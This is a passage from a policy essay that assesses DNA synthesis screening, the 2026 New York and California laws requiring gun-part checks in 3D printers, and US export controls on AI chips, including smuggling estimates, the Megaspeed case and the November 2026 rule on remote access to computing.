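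Evading screening was easy in 2023 for a trained buyer who wanted fragments of one virus. It is probably harder now, at least where suppliers have updated their software, though only another round of real orders could confirm that. DNA screening has one lasting advantage over a printer's checker, because nobody can download a way past it and use it at home. Anyone copying a successful DNA order still has to place it with a supplier, who may have corrected the mistake by then.

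The delay is the hardest of the four to judge, because there is no known attack to compare with. Screening should most delay people seeking viruses such as smallpox, which survive only in guarded laboratories, because synthetic DNA is almost the only other way to get them. It gains less time against pathogens that people can collect from nature. Gronvall notes that biologists also have many ways to alter an organism's DNA without ordering a new sequence. She supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and would spend more on vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

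## Can a printer recognise a gun part? The 2026 state laws

In 2026, New York and California passed laws that could put a check for gun parts inside 3D printers, because nobody is in a position to question someone who prints a gun at home. A DNA supplier, by contrast, can question a customer before it makes anything.

California already bans anyone without a manufacturer's licence from printing a gun, and a 2023 law allows lawsuits against people who knowingly give gun files to unlicensed residents. 3D Printing Industry's *California Targets 3D Printers in New Bill* explains that legislators turned to the printers themselves because people can easily copy and alter files, and because a prosecution comes too late if the gun already exists. Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored the California bill, argued that the state could not deal with the threat "without an intervention at the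 manufacturing stage", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

### New York's law

New York's governor signed its law on 27 May 2026. LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) shows that it was part of a budget bill that both houses passed the day after the final version appeared. Once the main requirement takes effect, nobody may sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has blocking technology. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines this as hardware or software that stops every print job until an algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part.

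The state has 90 days to assemble a group of experts on 3D printing, AI, firearms and product safety, and the group has a year to recommend standards. A state agency then has nine months to write rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If every stage takes its full time, the ban will start in 2029. But if the experts report that blocking is not technologically feasible, the agency doesn't have to write any rules until they decide that it is.

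The agency may also build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer manufacturers, software companies and other experts. A checker needs examples to compare with. But scans of seized guns could include designs that nobody has published, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. The law requires safeguards and forbids recipients from publishing the files.

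The budget bill also created two offences concerning files, listed in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.10*. One covers knowingly distributing gun-making code to anyone who lacks both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence. The other covers possessing the code with intent to make a gun illegally or to pass the code to such a person. Both are class A misdemeanours, punishable by up to 364 days in jail, although Farrar described the distribution offence as a felony. New Jersey punishes distribution far more heavily. New York exempts people who reasonably believe that the recipient won't misuse the code. That should protect an engineer who sends a design to a colleague, but someone who posts it publicly online would struggle to claim that belief.

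### California's late change

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2047 in February 2026 with fixed deadlines. The June version required California's Department of Justice to publish performance standards by September 2028 and banned sales of printers without blocking technology from December 2029. In *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), staff of the California Senate Committee on Public Safety questioned whether the department had the expertise to write such standards. They had also heard that the standards body ASTM would not publish its own until a few months before the deadline.

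In August, senators replaced the deadlines with a condition. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the department to check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard. If ASTM has published one that shows blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own guidance or rules. The sales ban starts a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking. The governor signed the bill on 26 September.

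Kerry Stevenson, who writes about 3D printing, suspects that the senators knew the bill would not work and wanted ASTM to take the blame (*California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*). The committee staff's doubts suggest a simpler explanation, that the state did not know how to write the standard itself. Fabbaloo's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* calls an ASTM standard "very unlikely", but the staff had heard that one was coming.

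The two laws differ in several other ways:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers, and machines that cut objects from solid material | 3D printers only |
| What the check must stop | Guns, unfinished frames, other major components and machine-gun conversion parts | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices |
| Who is exempt | Buyers with both gun licences, after the attorney general approves | Printers used only for entertainment props; the department may add others |
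| Start, if each stage takes its full time | 2029 | 2031, if ASTM publishes in mid-2028 |
| Penalty for selling a printer without the check | Court orders and private lawsuits, plus $5,000 a machine for a "gun industry member" | The act sets none |

The New York penalty comes from the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). A court may have to decide whether an ordinary printer company counts as a gun industry member. California's exemption is also awkward because a shop can't know whether a buyer will use a printer only for props. The June text exempted licensed gun manufacturers, but the final text does not.

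### Why a gun part is hard to recognise

The simplest check would block any file whose digital fingerprint matches that of a known gun file. This would catch only exact copies, so supporters of the laws want software that compares shapes.

Such software measures features of an object, such as its proportions, the curves of its surfaces, and the size and spacing of its holes. It turns the measurements into a list of numbers and calculates how close that list is to the one for each gun part in the library. If any of those lists is close enough, the printer refuses the job. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, reports that Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photo. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops this technology, told Lieb that it was "mature" and ready to use.

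The law requires software to work out what a part is for. Matching shapes may well be a mature technology, but it isn't enough to do this, because a part's function also depends on its material and on the parts around it. A short metal tube, for example, could belong to a gun or a bicycle pump. DNA screening is easier because a gene's sequence largely determines which protein a cell will make from it, and banknotes are easier still because they carry a printed mark.

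Rory Mir of EFF gave Lieb the example of an S-shaped wall hanger, which might resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. A film prop can also look exactly like a pistol but have no working parts, and a working component may not look like a gun at all.

The state also has to decide where the check should run. California's June version described two main designs. In one, the printer accepts jobs only from approved slicing software, which checks the 3D model before converting it into G-code. This software can check the whole shape directly, but the owner can't use other slicers, including free ones. In the other, the printer's built-in software checks the G-code. The owner can use any slicer, but the checker has to work out the shape from a long list of movements.

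A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the Public Safety Committee that printers lack the computing power to check files for gun parts. Manufacturers would therefore have to check the files on their own servers, where they could see everything their customers print. A faster processor in the printer might avoid that, but it would cost more, and the printer would still need updates as new gun designs appeared.

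Many home printers also work offline and run software that owners can modify, so the state would have little control over the check after the sale. The June version of AB 2047 would have made it a crime to disable the check with intent to make guns. EFF argued that this would effectively criminalise independent open-source software for printers, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. The committee's staff thought ordinary hobbyists were safe because prosecutors would have to prove intent to make a gun, and this reading fits the text better. The final version dropped the offence.

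### False alarms and missing tests

A checker that blocks looser matches will catch more gun parts but also refuse more harmless designs. If it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless designs, a hobbyist who prints 200 different designs a year would have an 87% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 18%. A DNA supplier can resolve a false alarm by asking the customer for documents, but the owner of a home printer can't appeal unless the manufacturer hires people to review refusals.

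Neither committee's analysis cites a measured error rate for any product, although Everytown told legislators that the necessary technology already exists. The Public Safety Committee's staff also could not find any existing performance standards for this kind of software. A useful test would need gun parts that were not used to develop the software, and a large collection of ordinary brackets, pipes, hinges and toys. Until someone publishes such results, it is hard to tell whether a checker would be a minor nuisance or make printers unreliable.

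Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his organisation backed both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work".

### Teenagers and workshops

The best argument for the laws is that a check can stop many people even if experts get around it. Most buyers probably leave a printer's settings alone, just as many people in the 1990s used whatever encryption came with their browser. Everytown told legislators about teenagers who might be tempted to print a gun in a bedroom or basement. Some of them would give up if the printer blocked the job. Everytown Research's *Printing Violence* presents blocking as part of a strategy that also includes rules for printers in schools and libraries, and better moderation of gun files online.

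The cases Everytown gave the Judiciary Committee support this argument less well. Of seven discoveries by California police between September 2025 and February 2026, five involved a workshop, a manufacturing operation or someone with a criminal record. Even the San Jose teenager on the list had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. Someone who makes that many guns has a strong reason to get around a check. But police are more likely to find a large operation than a teenager who prints one pistol, so the list may understate casual printing.

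Bauer-Kahan's own example, the seizure of 167 guns and three 3D printers in Santa Rosa, is weaker because 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers. That suggests most came from a factory, since a gun printed at home normally has no serial number to remove.

### Recovered guns and the rules on kits

There are no good national figures for printed guns. Lieb reports that police submitted about 1,600 privately made crime guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the federal report did not include a count of printed ones. Some of the rise may be due to police getting better at recognising and reporting privately made guns.

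Everytown counted printed guns separately, using data from twenty cities, and found that recoveries rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, according to *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, 2026). This increase does not show what share of crime guns are printed, because a rise from 10 guns to 110 would give the same percentage.

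California police recovered three guns without serial numbers in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, when such guns made up 18.5% of reported crime guns. Recoveries had fallen 23% by 2023, and the last quarter of that year had the fewest since early 2020. These figures count printed guns together with guns made in other ways, including from kits.

A typical kit contains a nearly finished frame and the other parts of a gun, and the buyer completes the gun with ordinary tools. Sellers used to treat kits as unregulated because no single piece was legally a firearm. In April 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) changed its rules so that a kit counts as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun. Commercial sellers must therefore have a licence, add serial numbers and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in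 *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025, finding that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers at least some kits. People who may legally own guns can still make their own under federal law.

California went further in 2022. It required people to buy even unfinished frames through licensed dealers and banned knowingly possessing a gun without a valid serial number. Recoveries began to fall at about this time. The rules probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because recoveries had peaked in late 2021 and early 2022, slightly before the rules could have had much effect, and gun violence was also falling from its pandemic high.

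A rule on kits is likely to work better than a check in a printer. A kit has one purpose, so officials don't have to guess it from the shape of a part. The sellers are businesses that inspectors can find. Each gun also requires its own kit, while one file can be used to print any number of guns. The main weakness is that someone who can't buy a kit may print a frame instead. Printed guns became more common in Everytown's cities while California's total was falling, which is consistent with such a shift but doesn't prove it.

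California applies similar reasoning to machines by restricting sales of 3D printers and computer-controlled mills whose sole or primary function is making guns. The Public Safety Committee's staff say one mill, the $3,250 Ghost Gunner 3-S, comes programmed to make several assault-style weapons. A state can ban sales of such a machine to the public without restricting a school's 3D printer.

### How the printer laws score

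Neither sales ban is in force, so neither law has delayed anyone yet. If the bans take effect, people will by then have had gun files and unrestricted printers for well over fifteen years.

Coverage would also grow slowly. Owners can keep using old printers, though both laws appear to ban selling them second-hand without the check. If people replaced a tenth of the printers in use each year with ones that had the check, it would take nearly seven years for half of all printers to have it. Farrar expects manufacturers to add the technology to printers for every state, since they won't want to lose sales in New York and California. That would block the easiest way around the laws, buying a printer in another state, but it would not cover printers that people build themselves.

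A beginner would probably struggle to get around the check, but a workshop would find it much easier because people there have time, skill and a reason to experiment in private. A printed gun also doesn't have to get past anyone like the cashier who catches a counterfeit note.

The burden would fall on everyone who prints anything, and it has produced some unusual alliances. The ACLU's California branch, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm and several aerospace companies all opposed AB 2047. The final version then removed the exemption for industrial printers, so a factory that makes aircraft parts may have to run each design through a gun detector unless the department exempts it. Keeping some teenagers from printing guns would justify a check that ran inside the printer and rarely made mistakes. A check that sent every design to the manufacturer would be much harder to justify,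 especially if serious gunmakers could avoid it.

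## Can access to machines be denied? AI chips and rented computing

New York and California want printers that block certain jobs, whereas the United States has mostly tried to keep AI chips from certain customers. Denying access is more realistic for chips than for printers because leading AI chips cost about $30,000 each, come from a handful of suppliers, and are needed by the thousands to train a large model. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from BIS to send the fastest chips to China, and for most of that time BIS has normally refused to grant one.

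### How the rules define a restricted chip

BIS restricts chips by their performance, since a manufacturer could easily get around a list of product names. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

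The first rule, published on 7 October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second threshold targeted training, in which thousands of chips constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for China that had slower links but did arithmetic just as fast.

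| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | When restrictions on sales to China began |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | October 2022 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | At its launch |

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. This stops a manufacturer from splitting a powerful chip into several small ones that each fall below the limit. The revision also covered sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so a Chinese company could no longer buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Two companion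 rules, which the National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* summarises, dealt with chipmaking equipment and particular Chinese companies.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the rules would have covered a chip of its size. It does arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed, which makes it poor for training, but it reads its memory slightly faster than the H100. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is generating an answer, so the H20 was good for running models. BIS had again limited one kind of performance but not another. It began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, and the government agreed a few months later to grant them.

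### From worldwide limits to sales in China

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights, though eighteen close allies would have been largely exempt. Most other countries could each have imported chips with a combined TPP of 790 million over three years, equal to about 50,000 H100s, with more for companies that met security conditions.

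The rule would have made it much harder to send chips to China through a third country, because officials would have noticed if a small country suddenly imported a large number. But it also restricted buyers in countries such as India and Switzerland, which nobody accused of smuggling. The American chip industry's trade association complained that officials had written the rule without formally consulting companies and called it "poorly calibrated" (SIA, 2025). The association's members sell the chips, so they would have opposed most limits. But allied governments also objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

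This left a gap, because a company in Malaysia or Singapore could again buy the fastest chips without a licence if it had no parent company in China or another restricted country.

The administration then relaxed the controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and nearly seven times as fast as an H20. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for such chips with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and it reads memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

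Exporters must also meet several conditions listed in the Federal Register. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Sales to China must not use factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer has to check its own customers so that it doesn't give banned organisations remote access.

The cap is generous, since Nvidia could apply to send 500,000 H200s to China if American customers bought a million. Supporters of such sales say they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and give Nvidia money for research. Critics object that the government was trying to stop smugglers from delivering the same chips.

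### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers start with cases that prosecutors or journalists have uncovered and estimate how many they have missed. They usually count in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100. ChinaTalk warns that this measure ignores memory and software, so it is a rough guide to what a chip can do in practice.

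The most thorough estimate of chip smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Known cases up to the end of 2025 add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that the true total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

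The range is wide largely because it is unclear how much smuggling goes undetected. If the median is right, investigators and reporters had found about 45% of the smuggled compute. They had found less than a fifth if the true figure is at the top of the range, and nearly all of it if the figure is at the bottom. Epoch AI's figures imply that China got about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic factories, so smuggled chips could make up anything from a fifth to more than half of the country's total.

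CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Online listings for smuggled chips suggested a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Its estimate is lower than Epoch AI's, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because CNAS counted chips in one year while Epoch AI counted computing power over several, and each newer chip has more computing power than an H100.

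Trade records give separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, since exporters have more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than importers do to Chinese customs. But two countries' records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

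Individual documents show a much smaller trade. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they total about $15 million, a tiny part of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the records mentioned by name. Even so, the gap means that the large estimates rest mainly on a few big criminal cases.

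Large-scale smuggling probably began only when the legal alternatives disappeared. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress that he knew of no public evidence of it before October 2023. Until then, Chinese companies could still buy the H800. By early 2024, people in the industry were telling him about large operations that moved H100s. Journalists later interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks.

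### The Megaspeed case

The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that split off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials became suspicious partly because the company was buying more chips than its known data centres could hold.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating whether Megaspeed and other companies had lied about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records that May, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Commerce and Justice Departments said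 in a joint statement in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges that mention Megaspeed by name. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that three men conspired to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed and its customers, among others. One of them allegedly used his own companies to hide who was ordering the servers. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) puts the value of the servers at about $2.5 billion. No court has tested these allegations. Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections and has hired a law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed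 says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

An eight-chip server costs very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 67,000 chips. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s. If the allegations are true, this one scheme could therefore have supplied enough chips for a run that the 2023 executive order would have required an American company to report, although the chips may have gone to many different buyers.

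The smugglers allegedly kept non-working replicas of the servers to show to American inspectors after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). An inspector counting boxes could miss this, but a location check like the one in Nvidia's tracking software would catch it, because a replica has no working chip to sign the server's message. The alleged scheme is a good argument for making such checks compulsory.

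Singapore is also prosecuting a separate group. In November 2026 it charged a fifth person over alleged fraud in the purchase of 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

### Why renting was legal

Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad instead of smuggling chips. Megaspeed also sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Until November 2026, this was generally lawful as long as the chips had reached Malaysia legally.

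BIS's rules did not cover rented computing because of how BIS understood the word "export". A company exports a chip when it ships the chip abroad, and exports software when it sends someone the code. A customer who rents a chip in Malaysia receives neither, and only sends in data and gets back results. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power in this way was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners could use over the internet but not download.

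That made sense when remote customers mostly wanted ordinary business computing, but much less once the chip controls were meant to limit how much computing Chinese developers could do. BIS narrowed the gap slightly in May 2025, when it warned that a cloud company might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, though few customers would admit to doing so.

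The amount of computing power for rent is large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of American AI chips from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of these are available to rent. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million. If Chinese companies rented only a tenth of the chips on offer, they would increase their computing power by nearly half.

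Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the main export-control law so that BIS could require a licence for using a controlled item remotely, as it already can for shipping one. Lawler told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law when BIS acted on its own in November.

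### The November 2026 rule

BIS filed the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual disclaimer from an agency that will have to enforce it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to certain foreign-based or foreign-owned companies. It covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. It does not classify the renting itself as an export.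 The bureau will judge each application separately.

The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Malaysia bought chips to serve local companies and later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner needs a licence for the change. A centre already serving such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 units each. The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work over a network as if they were one.

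This limit is strict for training the very largest models. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But smaller models can still be very useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, a leading model when released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. A data centre just below the limit could repeat that run in about five months.

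The limit is also easier to avoid when a company only wants to run models. It could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres and serve its customers from all of them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to find out whether BIS would count the sites together, and to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers. The advice is sensible, but companies that follow it could stay below the limit while providing much the same service.

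A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". There is an exception for companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports regularly to BIS. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. BIS also threatens import restrictions or new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

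The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule but brings back part of it for the places where officials think the danger is greatest. It is more precise and will not affect most lawful buyers, but smugglers can move to countries it does not cover. C4ADS traced shipments through Malaysia, Vietnam and India. Exports to Vietnam already needed a licence, but India is not on the new list.

Chinese companies can still rent unlimited computing power for recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from shutting down an ordinary part of their business abroad. But recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, and a cloud company doesn't normally see what its customers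 are computing. A customer that rents 10,000 chips for recommendations and uses half of them for something else might be hard to catch.

Enforcement therefore depends on the companies that sell and operate the chips. They have to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. Under American export law, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so the company can't protect itself by refusing to ask. In 2024 the government proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their customers' identities, but the rule was never finalized. The due diligence requirement achieves some of what that rule would have done, but abroad.

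The rule also doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. Lawler's bill could cover that company, since it would control the remote use itself. American officials can at least inspect data centres in the United States more easily than foreign ones.

### Chinese AI with fewer chips

The clearest sign that the controls have restricted China's supply is how hard Chinese companies have worked to get foreign chips. They have set up front businesses in several countries and paid to rent computers abroad, which they wouldn't do if they could buy something as good at home. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

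China could not make enough chips itself. In 2024 Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI. The gap in computing power was somewhat smaller than the gap in chip counts, because the 910B does arithmetic roughly twice as fast as Nvidia's H20. But the H20 has much faster memory and software that developers already know.

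The main limit on Huawei has been manufacturing. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, so Chinese factories have to use older ones, which are slower and waste more chips. Since December 2024 the United States has also restricted the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Some of Huawei's supply also came from abroad. In 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart an Ascend chip and found a component made by TSMC, which had not been allowed to supply Huawei since 2020. The November rule is meant to prevent this by giving TSMC and similar manufacturers fewer ways to show that a customer's chip is not a restricted one.

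Chinese models have kept improving despite the controls. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, which Kapoor and Narayanan put at most a few months behind the best private ones. If the controls were meant to stop China from developing advanced AI, they have failed.

DeepSeek is the usual example of progress with limited equipment. It used H800 chips, whose slow links could easily have left them waiting for data much of the time. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data while the rest kept calculating. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and designed the model to use only about 5% of its weights for each token.

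There are at least three reasons to be careful with this example. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal until October 2023, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese developers can do without good chips. The reported figure covers only the final run, not earlier experiments, which can use much more computing power. And Allen points out that a company that had used smuggled H100s would have a reason to hide it, although that is not evidence that DeepSeek used any.

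Test scores also measure only what one copy of a model can do. The supply of chips determines how many people can use the model, how long it can work on each problem and how many experiments its developers can run. A country with a tenth of a rival's computing power might produce a model that is nearly as good but get far less work done with it. That matters to an army that wants thousands of AI agents or a company that wants AI to speed up its research, but much less to a small group that wants help with one dangerous project.

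### Did the controls work or backfire?

Supporters of the controls can point to the difference in quantity. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. American companies had sold about ten times as many worldwide. Some of that difference would exist without the controls, because American companies have spent far more on data centres. But Chinese companies were willing to buy more chips than they could get, so the controls probably account for a good part of it.

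Supporters also argue that the rules looked weaker than they were because the government kept changing them. The H800 was legal for a year, then the H20 for well over a year, and renting was legal until November 2026. They say a consistent policy without such large gaps would have gained more time. This is persuasive about the H800, which was nearly as good as the chip it replaced. It is less persuasive about future rules, because the commercial pressure to sell to China that caused many of the gaps remains.

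Critics say the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry and gave that industry customers. Before 2022, Chinese developers preferred Nvidia, and Huawei had trouble selling them its chips. The controls then removed Huawei's main competitor from much of the market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Gallagher and colleagues found the same pattern in older controls.

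This is a serious drawback, but it is easy to exaggerate how much of it the chip controls caused. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first of these controls. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even though Nvidia was allowed to sell it. A government that wants to be independent of American chips will probably keep trying whatever the United States permits, so selling H200s may not do much to keep China dependent on them in the long run.

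Extra customers can't help Huawei much until it has the equipment and memory to make more chips, so the controls on chipmaking equipment limit the harm the chip controls might do. If Chinese factories overcome those shortages in the next few years, critics of the chip controls will have a much stronger case, because the United States will have lost both the market and the ability to restrict it.

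The claim that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient is weaker. They did invent useful methods, and their lack of chips was probably part of the reason. But every AI company benefits from lower costs, and DeepSeek published many of its techniques, so an American company with ten times as many chips can use those techniques too. Publishing a good method may narrow the gap between what two companies can do with the same number of chips, but it doesn't give either of them more chips.

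### Delay, coverage, evasion and burden

The delay to Chinese models appears to be short, and not all of it can be attributed to the controls. China's best models are some months behind, but they might have been behind without any controls, and developers there can also train on the outputs of American models. The delay in how widely China can use AI is probably longer, since that depends directly on the number of chips, but nobody has measured it well. American officials also never said in advance how much time they expected to gain, so it is hard to judge whether the controls have succeeded.

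The rules covered direct sales of the fastest chips well but almost everything else poorly. For the first year, Chinese companies could legally buy a close substitute, and for four years they could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. Since November 2026 the rules have also covered large foreign data centres, but they leave out small ones, recommender systems and probably data centres in the United States. BIS can also approve sales of H200s, which are as fast as the chips it set out to restrict in 2022.

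Evading these controls is much harder than evading controls on a file, because someone has to create companies, deceive suppliers, move heavy equipment across borders and risk prison. That stops casual buyers but not a well-funded organisation. Large operations have an advantage, because a front company that fools a supplier once can order thousands of servers. For smaller buyers, the extra cost may be low. The universities in the C4ADS study paid about $30,000 a chip, close to an ordinary price for an H100, although the records don't show whether they also paid middlemen elsewhere in the contract. But smuggled chips need repairs and eventually replacement, so smugglers have to keep evading the controls.

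Almost all chip users, including everyone who buys a phone or a laptop, are unaffected. The burden falls on Nvidia and its competitors, on Chinese companies with harmless uses for the chips, and now on buyers in five countries who may wait months for a licence because of what some of their neighbours did. Cloud companies also have a fair complaint about the November rule. BIS had told them since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and some built data centres on that basis. Morrison Foerster describes as "contestable" the rule's claims about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal.

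## How long does a computing threshold last?

Controls on chips work only while the dangerous result requires many chips. The number needed shrinks every year because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. Researchers use the term "algorithmic efficiency" for how much capability a given amount of compute yields.

Several AI laws are also based on the assumption that a dangerous model takes a lot of compute to train. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Such a rule is easy to follow because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But the threshold stays the same while training becomes more efficient.

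### How fast the requirement falls

Suppose a model with some ability first takes *C* operations to train, and training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, training a model with the same ability takes *C*/*g*ᵗ operations.

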